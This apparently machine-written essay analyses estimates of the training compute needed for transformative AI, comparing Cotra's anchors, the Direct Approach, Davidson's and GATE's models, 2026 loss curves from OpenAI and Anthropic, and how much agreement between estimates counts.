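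Together, their inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their growth rate was too low by a factor of 3, which is the product of 2.3 for algorithms and 1.3 for physical compute. Over six years, this compounds to a factor of almost 700. Going from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to 10^35 would take 21 years at the expected rate and 11 at the actual one. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the arrival date moved from 2043 to 2030.

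These results test how fast developers are approaching the compute requirement, not the requirement itself. The requirement doesn't depend on spending or hardware prices, and the rate of algorithmic progress matters only when converting it from one year to another. Cotra's estimate of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms could be too high or too low by a factor of 100,000 without changing any input on the report card.

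Alexander rules out the short-horizon anchor, which assumes a horizon of seconds, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. He also thinks a horizon of years is unlikely, since people can divide most projects into shorter pieces. But models trained mostly on short feedback now finish much longer tasks, so his evidence favours the short-horizon anchor.

He also points out that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same forecast as the full mixture, and wonders whether this was good design or luck. The two forecasts are close because Cotra put as much probability above that anchor as below it.

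Alexander judged several earlier critics, including Yudkowsky, by the same record. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. The only sharp change since Cotra's report came in 2024, when models began to think for longer before answering, and Alexander doubts it was large enough to matter on Cotra's scale. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra forecast either because deep learning produced results quickly or because researchers found something better, and deep learning did produce results quickly.

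The blogger nostalgebraist objected that an elaborate model can depend on one or two guesses. His main example was Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, and he mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Hobbhahn criticised Cotra for entering such quantities as single numbers. Using a range for algorithmic progress might have shown how strongly her dates depended on it. She assigned a probability of 10% or less to dates as early as those typically forecast now, and with a range she would probably have assigned more.

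### How far are the largest training runs from each estimate?

AI companies seldom disclose how much compute they use. However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

The largest run anywhere was probably bigger. Epoch AI put the record at 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2025. Physical compute has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, which would give roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP by late 2026. That estimate could be too high, because outsiders overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models.

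The table restates each estimate for 2026 algorithms, using the fast and slow rates from earlier, and divides the result by the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. For a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the ratios are one-sixth as large.

| Estimate | Requirement with 2026 algorithms (FLOP) | Ratio to a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime | 1.4 × 10^25 to 6.0 × 10^26 | 0.14 to 6 |
| Cotra, short horizon | 1.4 × 10^28 to 6.0 × 10^29 | 140 to 6,000 |
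| Direct Approach, 2024 refit, reduced for imitation | 2.5 × 10^28 to 3.1 × 10^29 | 250 to 3,100 |
| Davidson, 20% of cognitive tasks | 1.4 × 10^29 to 6.0 × 10^30 | 1,400 to 60,000 |
| Direct Approach, 2024 refit, upper bound | 3.5 × 10^30 to 4.3 × 10^31 | 35,000 to 430,000 |
| Barnett's best guess | 3.7 × 10^30 to 2.4 × 10^31 | 37,000 to 240,000 |
| Cotra, genome | 4.1 × 10^30 to 1.8 × 10^32 | 41,000 to 1.8 million |
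| Cotra, medium horizon | 4.1 × 10^31 to 1.8 × 10^33 | 410,000 to 18 million |
| Cotra, combined | 1.4 × 10^32 to 6.0 × 10^33 | 1.4 million to 60 million |
| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 1.4 × 10^33 to 6.0 × 10^34 | 14 million to 600 million |
| GATE, if the figure is Cotra's | 4.3 × 10^33 to 1.9 × 10^35 | 43 million to 1.9 billion |
| Cotra, long horizon | 1.4 × 10^35 to 6.0 × 10^36 | 1.4 billion to 60 billion |
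| Cotra, evolution | 1.4 × 10^38 to 6.0 × 10^39 | 1.4 trillion to 60 trillion |

Developers have reached only the lifetime anchor. At the fast rate, the largest training run of early 2025 had already passed its median, while at the slow rate the largest run of late 2026 roughly equals it. The newest models have had little time to affect the economy, but those of early 2025 have had nearly two years and have not made it grow fast enough to double every two and a half years. The lifetime median is therefore probably too low.

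The same reasoning raises Cotra's combined median. Suppose that 10^26 FLOP or less is too little with 2026 algorithms. Removing that part of her distribution raises the median by less than a factor of ten, under the earlier bell-curve approximation with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude.

The abilities of today's models are a reason to lower it again. AI has finished week-long software tasks and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. gw thinks the solution came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or from a model built on the same pretraining. If OpenAI's runs are also near 10^26 FLOP, training a model that can do such work takes at least 140 times less compute than the short-horizon median and 400,000 times less than the medium-horizon one. Feedback that spans hours or days seems less necessary for difficult intellectual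 work than Cotra supposed.

Moving ten percentage points of weight from each of her medium- and long-horizon anchors to the short-horizon one lowers the combined median by a factor of 20 to 30, as calculated earlier. The two adjustments have opposite effects, so whether her median now looks too high depends on a judgement about how far the weights should move.

The Direct Approach, with the refitted scaling law, predicts more specifically that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 2026 algorithms should pass as human for about 2,000 to 3,300 tokens, or at most 2,500 words. If the length of convincing text measured economic usefulness, such a model could do little more than write a short report. A week of programming is far more than that, so the 21,000-token target is either stricter than necessary or measures the wrong ability.

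In GATE, with the documented 2025 baseline, even the largest training run of 2026 falls short of the level at which AI can take on more tasks, with or without extra inference. The model therefore implies that AI could do no more of the economy's tasks in late 2026 than at the start of 2025. Over that period, the length of software tasks AI could finish rose from less than two hours to about a week.

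### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

The Direct Approach uses loss as a guide to ability, and in late 2026 two companies published data that can be used to test this. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the result. He proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, which is another name for cross-entropy loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

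OpenAI measured 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of its own code. Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December with a similar curve for Claude. He agreed that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

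| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without reasoning at length first, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 lower. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to scores only among models with similar later training. Kaplan concluded, as quoted by Faisal, that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

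This supports Barnett and Besiroglu's decision to call their estimate an upper bound on compute. A low enough loss may guarantee that a model has the ability they want, but another model could gain it at a higher loss, with less pretraining.

Over longer periods, each measure has sometimes improved more than the other. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's best score on the public index rose from 147 for o3 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in the last eight months of that period alone. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

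In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up to match, as METR researchers noted on 5 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the explanation they proposed. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss stays flat. OpenAI's models may have gained more from lower loss in some years and more from better use of output tokens in others.

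The researchers presented this as a hypothesis, and the tests may be part of the reason progress looks steady. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that abilities were becoming harder to measure, and a test too easy for the newest models would hide a sudden improvement. The units of a capability index are also arbitrary, so a trend that is straight on one scale could curve on another.

### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster in 2026?

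The change of pace is surprising because, under a scaling law, loss should fall by less each year when effective compute grows at a steady rate. Cotra and Denain instead found a sevenfold speed-up in February 2026, which METR now estimates at fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after two years of stalled pretraining. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would also have had unused computing capacity by then. GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for another scale-up.

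Anthropic's data fit this account fairly well, since a company that never stalled would have less to catch up on. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was almost flat.

Catching up doesn't account for all of the improvement. Spread evenly from GPT-3.5's release in late 2022 to November 2026, the fall averages about 0.047 a year, still about twice the 0.022 a year before 2026.

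The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. He also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and if the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so progress before 2026 would look too slow and the later acceleration too large. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

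The sample consists of code, so a developer could also lower the loss by training on more code, without improving the model elsewhere. oaoage reports that Kaplan listed this kind of adjustment among the weaknesses of using loss to set safety limits, along with changes to how the test presents the text.

The remaining explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Coding agents can now write training code and run experiments, and Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of better training methods as early as 2027. If this feedback loop has already started, the compute needed for transformative AI will fall faster than any constant rate implies.

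A comparison between companies casts some doubt on this. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speedup, but nobody credited them for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning later. Each company sped up once, whereas a feedback loop would keep increasing the pace.

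His comparison concerns test scores, so it bears only indirectly on loss. But catching up explains when OpenAI's change happened and why it was sharper, without requiring a new cause. AI assistance may well have played a part too, and the published curves don't show how much each contributed.

The faster fall also can't be converted into effective compute without knowing the irreducible loss for this code. Suppose loss fell from 0.90 to 0.78 between February and November 2026, and the refitted scaling law's exponent of 0.178 applied to code. The gain in effective compute would then be

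[(0.90 − E) / (0.78 − E)]^(1/0.178).

This is about 2-fold if E is zero, 7-fold if E is 0.5 and 170-fold if E is 0.7, so the same measurements could reflect ordinary progress or a dramatic leap. OpenAI plotted the losses against time. Plotting them against training compute would help to tell which it was, and Raschka said he would love to see that chart.

### What pretraining compute leaves out

When Cotra and Barnett wrote, pretraining accounted for nearly all the computation behind a language model. Raschka describes a newer arrangement in which pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it draw on that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge by supplying tools and managing long tasks. Epoch AI adds that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to tell how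 much each contributed.

Two models with the same pretraining can differ greatly in ability, as GPT-4o and o3 do, if one gets more reinforcement learning and uses more compute at inference. Training compute includes the reinforcement learning but not the extra inference compute. A forecaster who looks only at the size of pretraining runs will overestimate how far AI is from being transformative.

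Developers can also choose how to divide their compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining loss would encourage them to train smaller models and then apply more reinforcement learning. Transformative AI would then need less pretraining compute, even if the total did not fall.

Reinforcement learning may still have limits that more pretraining would overcome. For work that a computer can't check, most of a model's ability may continue to come from pretraining, in which case the older estimates would remain more accurate.

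### How much should agreement between estimates count?

Several of the published medians lie between 10^35 and 10^36.5 FLOP, which could give the impression that separate lines of evidence point to the same answer. Agreement is strong support only when the methods could easily have disagreed. Suppose n estimates each have a standard deviation of σ orders of magnitude, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average has a standard deviation of

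σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If five independent estimates each had a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, their average would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 orders of magnitude. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average's standard deviation would be about 3.7, hardly better than that of one estimate.

Davidson's and GATE's totals both come from Cotra's, so if her figure is wrong, theirs are too. Barnett's best guess is his own adjustment of the Direct Approach. These estimates therefore rest on two original calculations, and counting them as five or six separate findings would give those two too much weight.

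Judgement can also make estimates agree without any copying. Cotra chose the weights for her anchors, Epoch AI's staff voted on the two main inputs to the Direct Approach, and the reduction for imitation was also a judgement call. Everyone making these choices could see the resulting estimate, and most knew what others had estimated. A forecaster is likely to look for an error if the first calculation gives 10^45 FLOP, but may stop there if it gives 10^35. Yudkowsky raised a similar suspicion about dates, noting that forecasts tend to put human-level AI about 30 years away, whatever year they are made. Cotra's 2020 report had a median in the early 2050s.

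Cotra's estimate and the Direct Approach come closest to being independent of each other, since one starts from brains and the other from text. For a time both gave about 10^35 FLOP, but they stopped matching when Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the scaling-law constants. The distributions are so wide that the earlier match was not good evidence for either estimate, and the gap between them now doesn't show that the methods conflict.
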